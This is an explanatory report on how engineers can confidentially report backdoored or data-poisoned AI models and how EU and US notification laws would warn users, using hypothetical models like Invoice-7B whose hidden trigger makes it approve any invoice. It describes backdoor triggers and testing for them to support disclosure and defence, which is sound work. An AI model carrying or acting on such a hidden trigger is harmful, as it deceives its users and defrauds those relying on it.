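A court can take years to compensate someone for losing a job, so many sources would prefer that their employer never find out who they are. A confidential source gives their name to someone who promises not to reveal it, while an anonymous source gives it to no one. Few AI reporting systems accept anonymous reports.

A source who needs legal advice can keep their identity separate from the evidence by having their lawyer, who knows their name, pass the finding to a coordinator under a case number. If someone hacks the coordinator, or a court orders it to hand over its files, those files won't contain the source's name.

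The coordinator will usually have questions, such as which revision the source means, so the source needs a way to receive and answer them. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where a source can answer questions and follow the report's progress without giving a name. Many news organisations use SecureDrop, free software that gives each source a random codename. The source connects through Tor, a network that hides their internet address, and uses the codename to log back in and read replies.

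These tools hide where a message came from, but the message itself can still reveal who sent it. In 2017 the news site The Intercept obtained a secret American intelligence report and gave the government a copy to check that it was genuine. Investigators noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed it. Records showed that six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. She received a prison sentence of more than five years.

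An engineer reporting a compromised model or dataset should not contact anyone about it from a work device or network. The intermediary should never show the company the original document, and should rewrite the source's account in its own words. Colleagues may recognise a favourite phrase, and some employers give each person a slightly different version of a document so that an exact quotation reveals who leaked it.

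Internal channels are especially hard to keep anonymous. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who used the channel SB 53 requires, particularly if only a few covered employees can use it. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify reporters.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the employer will say it didn't know who made the report. The source can prepare by giving their lawyer a dated statement of what they reported and when. If the employer later dismisses the source, the statement proves that they made the report, but they still need evidence that the employer suspected them.

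### Twelve people and a timestamp

Suppose 12 ExampleLab employees can open the training log. Each entry shows its exact time for six hours, and after that only its date. One of the employees, an engineer, copies an entry about poisoned data while its time is still visible, and the published warning quotes the entry in full, including the time. ExampleLab checks its access records and finds that only three of the 12 opened the log during those six hours.

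| What the warning reveals | Who could be the source |
|---|---|
| The public model fails a test | Anyone who has the model |
| A training log mentions poisoned data | 12 employees |
| The log entry is from June | 12 employees |
| The log entry is from 02:14 on 9 June | 3 employees |
| The source also attended a meeting on 10 June | 1 employee |

The timestamp increases ExampleLab's chance of guessing correctly from 8% to 33%. If a second, unrelated detail also fits only a quarter of the staff, the expected number of matches falls to 12 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.75, so two details that look harmless separately will often leave the source as the only match.

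The warning could have given only the month, June, and customers would have been just as safe, since they don't need the minute of a log entry to stop using a model. But removing the time wouldn't help if only one of the 12 had complained about the poisoned data at work, because that person would be the obvious suspect whether or not they were the source. An intermediary should ask about earlier complaints before it publishes, and should tell the source if it can't hide their identity.

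### Repeating the finding without the source

An intermediary can often replace the log with evidence that anyone could obtain. The engineer tells the intermediary the trigger and the affected revision but sends no documents. The intermediary downloads the public checkpoint from the hub, records the hash and runs the same comparison CERT/CC ran in the earlier timeline. Suppose the model approves 291 of 300 forbidden requests with the trigger and about six without it, and a second laboratory gets similar results on its own copy.

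The intermediary can now base the warning entirely on the public model, without mentioning the log. Customers no longer have to trust an unnamed source, and ExampleLab can't dismiss the finding as a disgruntled employee's invention.

ExampleLab will still wonder how an outsider found the trigger. If only a few employees know it, publishing it would cast suspicion on those employees, which is another reason to leave it out of the first advisory. The intermediary shouldn't claim to have found the trigger with a scanner if it didn't. It could still run one, and if the scanner recovers the trigger without help, the intermediary can truthfully publish that result.

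An intermediary that tests many models protects the source better. A report on Clerk-7B is unremarkable if the intermediary tests 200 popular models a year and publishes every result, but if it has never tested a model before, ExampleLab will ask who suggested this one. Waiting a few weeks would also make the report harder to connect with a particular meeting, but more people would download the model in the meantime.

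Only the log or a witness, not tests of the model, can establish that ExampleLab's managers knew about the backdoor and hid it. Customers can act without this information, so the intermediary can leave it out of the public warning. The engineer's lawyer can give the evidence to a regulator in confidence, because whistleblower and trade-secret laws offer the most protection for that kind of disclosure.

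This approach works less well for a model available only through a commercial service. The company can see who is testing the model and may change it before anyone repeats the result. The approach also fails if the engineer knows that the training data was poisoned but not what the trigger is. The intermediary could then look for the poisoned documents if the dataset is public, but if it is private, the warning may have to rely on the source's account.

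### How aviation protects people who report

American aviation has had a national system for confidential safety reports since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took it over the next year. NASA runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for most of it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others have sent it more than two million reports.

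The reports are confidential rather than anonymous, because each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the strip, return it to the reporter as proof of filing, and keep no copy. The public database usually gives only the month and a six-hour period for each event. In the ExampleLab case, a record that vague would have left all 12 employees as possible sources.

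If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter. NASA doesn't investigate the report and can't order anyone to act.

People also send reports because doing so can spare them a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was accidental;
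- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

NASA passes reports about crimes or accidents to the authorities without removing names. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot. The separate Aviation Safety Action Program partly addresses this problem. Under its agreements, an airline and the FAA, often with a union, favour correcting mistakes over punishing them.

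An AI version would need an operator that both employees and companies trusted, with enough technical staff to reproduce findings. The operator should probably not be the regulator. The law would have to protect the operator's files from lawsuits and public-records requests, at least until it had removed the names. The operator would also need agreements with model hubs so that an alert led quickly to a notice or a suspension.

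The waiver would be harder to copy because AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator has no suspension to waive. A company that accidentally trained on poisoned data might report it in return for a lower fine, provided it also warned its customers. ExampleLab's engineer has done nothing wrong and mainly fears dismissal, so they would need protection from retaliation instead. Someone who deliberately planted a backdoor should get no waiver, just as the aviation waiver excludes crimes.

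Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many of them make similar mistakes, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. But only a dozen people at one company may know about a poisoned checkpoint. A useful warning must name the model, which could identify the reporter even if the report is carefully edited.

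## What do existing notification laws require, and what carries over to AI?

Protecting reporters does little for downstream users if nobody has to warn those users. Of the laws most likely to apply to a compromised model, only the EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally requires a company to warn its users. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, companies report incidents to authorities, which may never tell the model's users.

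Older laws on data breaches, food, vehicles and blood are better at getting warnings to the people at risk, but they depend on records and responsibilities that hardly exist for public models. In the table, ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency and the FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | Who hears about it | Records that must already exist | Protection for the person who raised the alarm |
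|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw or a severe security incident | Manufacturer | 24 and 72 hours for authorities; no fixed number of hours for users | National response team, ENISA, affected users | List of main software components, from December 2027 | Confidentiality for voluntary reports |
| AI Act | Serious harm from a high-risk system | Provider of the system | 2 to 15 days | Authorities | Technical documentation and logs | EU whistleblower directive |
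| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | State authorities | No list of users | Some employees |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data | Organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for individuals | Authority; individuals at high risk | Internal record of breaches | EU whistleblower directive |
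| US food tracing | A request from the FDA | Companies that handle listed foods | 24 hours | FDA | Lot codes, sources and recipients | Food-company employees |
| US vehicle recall | A safety defect | Manufacturer | 5 working days for the regulator; 60 days for owners | Regulator, dealers, owners | Vehicle registrations | Industry employees |
| US blood lookback | A donor tests positive for HIV or hepatitis C | Blood centre, then hospital | 3 days, 45 days and 12 weeks | Hospitals, then patients | Donor, donation and patient records | None in the lookback rules |

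To see how these laws would apply, suppose an anonymous account called quietriver publishes a free model, Invoice-7B. The model reads invoices and decides whether to pay them, and a hidden trigger makes it approve any invoice. A volunteer in Spain publishes a 4-bit copy. ExampleBooks, a French company, builds the copy into accounting software that it sells to 3,000 businesses. A bookshop in Ohio downloads the original model and runs it on its own computer. A researcher then finds the trigger but no sign that anyone has used it to steal money.

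### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026. ENISA opened a single website for these reports that day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

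A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour report for a severe incident. The national response team that receives these reports passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available.

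According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. Where appropriate, it must tell all users and use a format that their software can read automatically. The Act sets no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team may warn users. According to the recitals (the Act's introductory explanations) reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), a notice on a website can be enough, with direct contact where it is possible and the risk justifies it. ExampleBooks should email its customers, because it has their addresses and their money is at risk.

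However, ExampleBooks may not have to do anything yet. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly discovered flaw need not be reported without evidence that an attacker has exploited it. The recitals also exclude flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing. A backdoor that nobody has used looks very much like one of these exempt flaws.

The rule on severe incidents may fill this gap. An incident is severe if it could weaken a product's protection of important data or functions, even if no harm has followed. A model that can approve fraudulent payments seems to meet that test. ExampleBooks could argue that the recitals describe attacks on a manufacturer's own development or release process, whereas its engineers merely chose a bad model. Requiring a report would protect customers better, but the company's reading is also plausible, and the Act is too new for there to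 be case law to rely on.

The deadlines start when the company is reasonably certain that it has a reportable problem, and it must investigate quickly. A customer complaint or a news story can trigger them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The researcher can therefore help ExampleBooks reach that certainty sooner by sending the model's full name and hash, with enough evidence for its engineers to confirm the backdoor the same day. Applus+ Laboratories' *Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations* notes that manufacturers must report exploited flaws in the components they use, so ExampleBooks must report an exploited flaw in the model even if the model's publisher is to blame.

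### Who falls outside the Act

The Act wouldn't treat ExampleBooks' software as a product if it ran entirely on the company's own servers and customers used it through a browser (Mondaq, *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*). This excludes a large share of AI products, although other EU security rules cover some online services.

The others in the example probably have no duties under the Act either. Quietriver and the Spanish volunteer charge nothing and sell no related service. The hub does not supply a product commercially merely by hosting it. The bookshop is a user, and no manufacturer has to warn it because it did not get the model from ExampleBooks.

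A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service could have to warn the model's users. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, says that free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. The open-source exemption also requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute the software, but many open-weight licences restrict use.

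The Act defines software as computer code, and it is also unclear whether a model's weights count. The accounting program built around the model clearly does, as does a malicious script shipped with a model, but a dataset of poisoned documents probably does not. According to Orrick, the Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to keep a bill of materials that covers at least a product's top-level components, so ExampleBooks might list only the volunteer's 4-bit copy. The company won't have to publish the list, though authorities can ask for it.

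Manufacturers that find a flaw in a component will also have to tell whoever maintains it. For Invoice-7B, that would mean alerting quietriver. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that the final guidance accepts established coordinated disclosure processes for this purpose, so ExampleBooks may be able to go through a coordinator rather than contacting quietriver directly.

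The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers without giving a separate start date, but Help Net Security and Mondaq say that stewards' reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027. A steward will have to report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developing the software, and inform users.

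A hub might be a steward for some projects, since the recitals count hosting as a form of support. If so, a breach after that date like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 could trigger these duties. But hosting alone may not be enough, because a steward must also play a main role in keeping the software viable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists steward status among the questions the guidance left unresolved. Even if a hub qualifies, a stranger uploading one bad model is not an attack on the hub's systems.

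The researcher can report voluntarily to a national response team or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. Reporting does not by itself increase the researcher's liability, but these rules do not protect an employee from dismissal. The new website does not yet accept voluntary reports, so the researcher would have to contact a response team some other way. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team must promptly inform the manufacturer, which would be a mistake if the manufacturer had planted the flaw.

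### Incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not postpone the reporting article. But it probably has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply, and the amendments delayed those. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

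Once it does, companies will have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A serious incident is one in which the system has led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. An unused backdoor has caused none of these. Paying invoices is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so ExampleBooks would probably not have to report even a theft.

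Suppose ExampleBooks used the model to decide who could get loans, a high-risk use. If the backdoor caused serious harm, the company would have to report it, investigate and correct the system. Before informing the authorities, it could not alter the system in a way that might hide the cause, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). ExampleBooks should therefore save a copy of the model before replacing it. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall.

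Companies will report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, with exceptions, when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Neither route requires the authority to email everyone who uses the affected model.

A separate article of the Act comes closer to requiring a user warning. If a high-risk system does not comply with the Act, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. A known backdoor could easily put a system in breach of the Act's cybersecurity requirements, so this duty might apply before anyone suffers harm. The duty also starts in December 2027 or August 2028 and covers only high-risk systems.

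Developers of general-purpose models must already give information to companies that build on those models and keep it up to date, but most free open-source models are exempt. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Invoice-7B is almost certainly too small to qualify.

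### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One such incident, similar to a compromised model, is an unauthorized change to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury. Theft of money would not qualify unless it reached the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

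Invoice-7B is far too small to fall under SB 53, and nobody knows who quietriver is. According to the statute on Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form is open to the public, so the researcher could use it. The form covers the date, a short description, the reason the incident is critical, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. The researcher would struggle to explain why the incident is critical, and the form does not cover the hashes or names of derived models that a warning would need.

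A report about a larger model might not reach its users either. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) says the state will share them with legislators and the governor, but may first remove what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly summary may help legislators decide whether the law works, but it comes too late for a company that needs to stop using a model.

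### Personal data breaches

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says these changes are still under negotiation, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

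When Invoice-7B's backdoor approves a false invoice, it does not breach anyone's personal data. But if a similar trigger made the model send customers' bank details to an attacker, the businesses using it would have to report the leak and might have to tell those customers. If ExampleBooks processed the data on the businesses' behalf, it would first have to inform them. Each organisation warns the people it deals with, so nobody needs a list of everyone affected.

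This chain reaches people whose data leaked, but not other companies that use the same model. A bakery whose invoices leaked would write to its customers and suppliers but would have no duty to tell the Ohio bookshop. The bookshop could be running a model with the same backdoor and would learn about it only if the news spread.

Breach notices seem to help modestly. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared US states before and after they passed breach-notice laws, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Many victims can do little once a criminal has their data. A warning about a backdoored model could have a larger effect, because someone who learns about the backdoor before an attacker uses it can prevent all the harm by switching the model off.

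If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, Article 34 also lets the organisation make an equally effective public announcement instead. A hub could likewise email the users it can identify and post a prominent notice for the rest.

### Tracing food

American food companies must know where each product came from and who received it next. A 2022 FDA rule adds a requirement to keep more detailed records for higher-risk foods such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and fresh-cut fruit. The original compliance date was 20 January 2026, but Congress has told the FDA not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028.

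The company that first packs lettuce gives each batch a lot code. Every later company records the code when it receives or ships the lettuce. If a factory mixes several batches into bagged salad, it gives the salad a new code and records which batches went into it. The companies keep these records for two years and must give them to the FDA within 24 hours of a request. The FDA can then trace a contaminated salad back to a farm and forward to other shops.

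Without such records, officials sometimes have to warn people about far more food than necessary. In November 2018, US health officials told people not to eat any romaine lettuce because they could not identify the source of an *E. coli* outbreak. Six days later, they narrowed the warning to lettuce from parts of California. Better records can also save time. In a Walmart test, tracing sliced mangoes to a farm took almost seven days with ordinary records and 2.2 seconds with a shared digital record. Walmart ran the test itself on only one product, and tracing an outbreak involving hundreds of suppliers would be harder.

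Models could use the same kind of records. A revision's hash would serve as its lot code, and a quantized copy would have its own hash, recorded with a link to the original. The Spanish volunteer would record that the 4-bit copy came from Invoice-7B, and ExampleBooks would record which copy it installed. An investigator could follow those two links in minutes, whatever the volunteer had called the copy.

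The trail would end at the volunteer's next recipient, because the volunteer doesn't know who downloaded the copy and the hub can identify only some of the downloaders. Food is easier to trace because a crate of lettuce can be in only one place, while one downloaded model can become 500 copies within hours. The FDA rule also traces food only as far as the shop and doesn't identify shoppers, so officials warn the public through the press.

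### Vehicle recalls

When an American carmaker decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It generally has to write to owners within 60 days of that report, and it usually repairs the fault for free. The letters can reach second-hand buyers because state registration records link each vehicle's identification number to its current owner.

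The regulator has said that owners leave about 25% of recalled vehicles unrepaired. J.D. Power, a market research company, reported in 2016 that owners had completed recall repairs on 73% of vehicles from model years 2013 to 2017, compared with 44% of those from 2003 to 2007. Older cars have often changed hands several times, and their owners are less likely to visit a dealer.

A 75% repair rate is much higher than the rate for the website warnings, after which at most about 40% of owners fixed the problem. It doesn't directly measure the letters' effect, because there is no control group and dealers also make recall repairs when customers bring cars in for other reasons. A free repair is also easier to accept than an instruction to replace a model and check six months of payments.

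Invoice-7B has no registered owners. Its hash works somewhat like a vehicle identification number, but every exact copy has the same hash. Quietriver won't write to anyone or pay for a replacement. Even if AI users responded as well as car owners, most would still be unprotected. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the sender could trace only 20%. If 75% of those acted, only 1,500 of the 10,000 would be safe.

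Registration would improve this, but a register of models would have to record what software people run on their own computers, which is much more intrusive than recording who owns a car. Cars also already need number plates, insurance and often an inspection, and copying a file is easier to hide than driving without plates.

Vehicle safety law also protects and sometimes pays employees who report defects. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a whistleblower whose information led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia. The money comes from penalties on the manufacturer, so this would not work against quietriver, because nobody can find them to impose a fine.

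### Blood lookback

Blood centres test every donation, but a test can miss a very recent infection. If a regular donor later tests positive for HIV or hepatitis C, earlier donations may have infected patients. US rules therefore require a lookback, which traces the donor's earlier donations to the people who received them.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 3 days of the positive screening test | The blood centre finds the earlier donations at risk, quarantines any it still has and alerts the hospitals that received others |
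| Within 45 days of that test | The blood centre tells the hospitals the result of a more specific test |
| Over the next 12 weeks | If that test shows a risk, the hospitals try to notify the patients or their doctors |

The search generally goes back to 12 months before the donor's last negative test. Blood centres and hospitals keep the necessary records for at least ten years. The patient learns about the risk without needing to know the donor's name.

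This is the best of the four models for a compromised publisher, because it includes a search for harm that nobody has reported. After confirming the backdoor in Invoice-7B, the hub should check everything else quietriver has uploaded. HiddenLayer's discovery of six more malicious repositories shows the value of searching further, although those came from a different account and HiddenLayer had to find them by matching code. If a poisoned dataset came from one contributor, its maintainers should check that person's earlier contributions too.

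The extra 12 months are also relevant to AI models. Suppose revision 9 of a model has a backdoor, and somebody tested revision 6 without finding one. Unless that test included the trigger, the first warning should also cover revision 6 and earlier revisions.

Blood centres also quarantine blood before confirming a problem. They lose some usable blood this way but avoid alarming patients over what may turn out to be a laboratory error. A hub does much the same when it suspends a model with a neutral notice before anyone has confirmed the problem.

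Blood transfusions can still be hard to trace years later. When American hospitals looked for people who might have caught hepatitis C from past transfusions, some could not find the records, and many of the patients had died. Tracing a model's users after several years would probably be even harder, since hubs may delete download records and companies replace employees and servers.

Lookback works mainly because somebody has to act at every step. The blood centre could lose its licence if it doesn't act, and the hospital has a continuing duty to its patients. But if quietriver ignores the researcher, no other organisation has to take over. Blood donors also have to identify themselves, whereas quietriver can open another account with a new email address.

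### Should hubs have to warn people?

When a publisher is anonymous, the hub is the obvious candidate to warn users instead. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives online marketplaces a similar duty, though small companies are exempt. If a marketplace learns that a trader used it to sell consumers an illegal product, it must inform everyone who bought the product in the previous six months, as long as it has their contact details. If it can't contact them all, it must publish the information on its site. The rule applies only to purchases from traders, so it doesn't cover free downloads from quietriver.

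Legislators could extend this duty to large model hubs. Once a coordinator confirmed that a model was compromised, the hub would email the users it could already identify and post a notice. This would add little privacy risk, since the hub would use existing records for a purpose most users would welcome. Waiting for confirmation would limit false alarms. If the law fined hubs for every missed warning, they would probably forward every scanner flag, and people would soon ignore the warnings.

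Requiring hubs to keep more records is harder to justify. Three months of download records would have covered the users of the fake privacy filter, but not most users of LAION-5B. Two years of records would have covered both groups, but the hub would also have had a long history of what millions of people had downloaded.

That history could also expose a reporter. Suppose an employee downloads their employer's public model at home to check it for a backdoor, then reports it anonymously. The employer could sue and ask a court to order the hub to name everyone who downloaded that revision in the previous month. If the model is obscure, the list may have only 15 names, and the employer may recognize the employee's. A law that lengthened retention would need to bar hubs from using the records for anything except warnings and restrict litigants' access to them. Even with those limits, the records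 could be stolen.

Download software could provide some of the benefit without any central record. The hub would publish a list of compromised revisions and file hashes. The software would regularly fetch the whole list and compare it with the models saved on the user's machine, so the hub would not learn which models the user had. Unlike a warning that appears only at download, this would catch models that people saved months ago. It would miss derived models until somebody added them to the list, and it would not reach machines that never go online.

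Hubs could also require publishers to prove who they are. This would give investigators someone to question and slow a banned attacker's return. But an attacker could steal an honest publisher's account or use someone else's identity documents, and researchers who publish under pseudonyms for good reasons would have to trust the hub with their names. A hub could instead make verification voluntary and show users which publishers are verified. This would help companies choose models without excluding anonymous volunteers.

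### Duties for companies and volunteers

Companies that sell AI products can warn users more easily than anonymous publishers can. ExampleBooks knows its 3,000 customers and sends them software updates. If it alerts them itself, the hub and the researcher don't need the customers' names.

The Cyber Resilience Act already comes close to requiring this, so changing it may be easier than creating a new system. The Commission could clarify that a manufacturer must report and warn users when someone confirms a backdoor in a model it ships, even if no attacker has used the backdoor. It could also require the bill of materials to name each model's revision, hash and known parents. ExampleBooks could then trace the volunteer's copy to Invoice-7B.

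The burden would fall heavily on small companies, which often know little about the origins of their models. It would be unfair to make ExampleBooks certify a complete lineage when the volunteer may have left it blank. The requirement might also encourage the company to guess. A more reasonable rule would require the company to record what it could find out and mark the rest as unknown. A customer who saw "parent unknown" would at least know that a search for Invoice-7B can't rule the product out.

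There is a good case for exempting volunteers from deadlines and fines. The Spanish volunteer earns nothing from the 4-bit copy and has no list of its users. They may be on holiday for the first 24 hours, or the first two weeks. Many volunteers would stop publishing if they could be fined, and people with cheaper computers would lose access to useful models.

This exemption would leave many users without a publisher who has a duty to warn them, because volunteers and other intermediaries handle a large share of downloads. Putting the duty on the hub would largely solve this, since the hub can add the same notice to every copy it identifies and email users who downloaded a copy while logged in. Volunteers would only need to keep a working contact address and label the parent model as accurately as they can.

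With these duties in place, ExampleBooks would warn its 3,000 customers and the hub would warn the Spanish volunteer. The hub would also warn the bookshop if the shop had logged in to download the model. Otherwise, the shop's best chance of a warning would be download software that checks saved models against the list, if someone there had installed a recent enough version.
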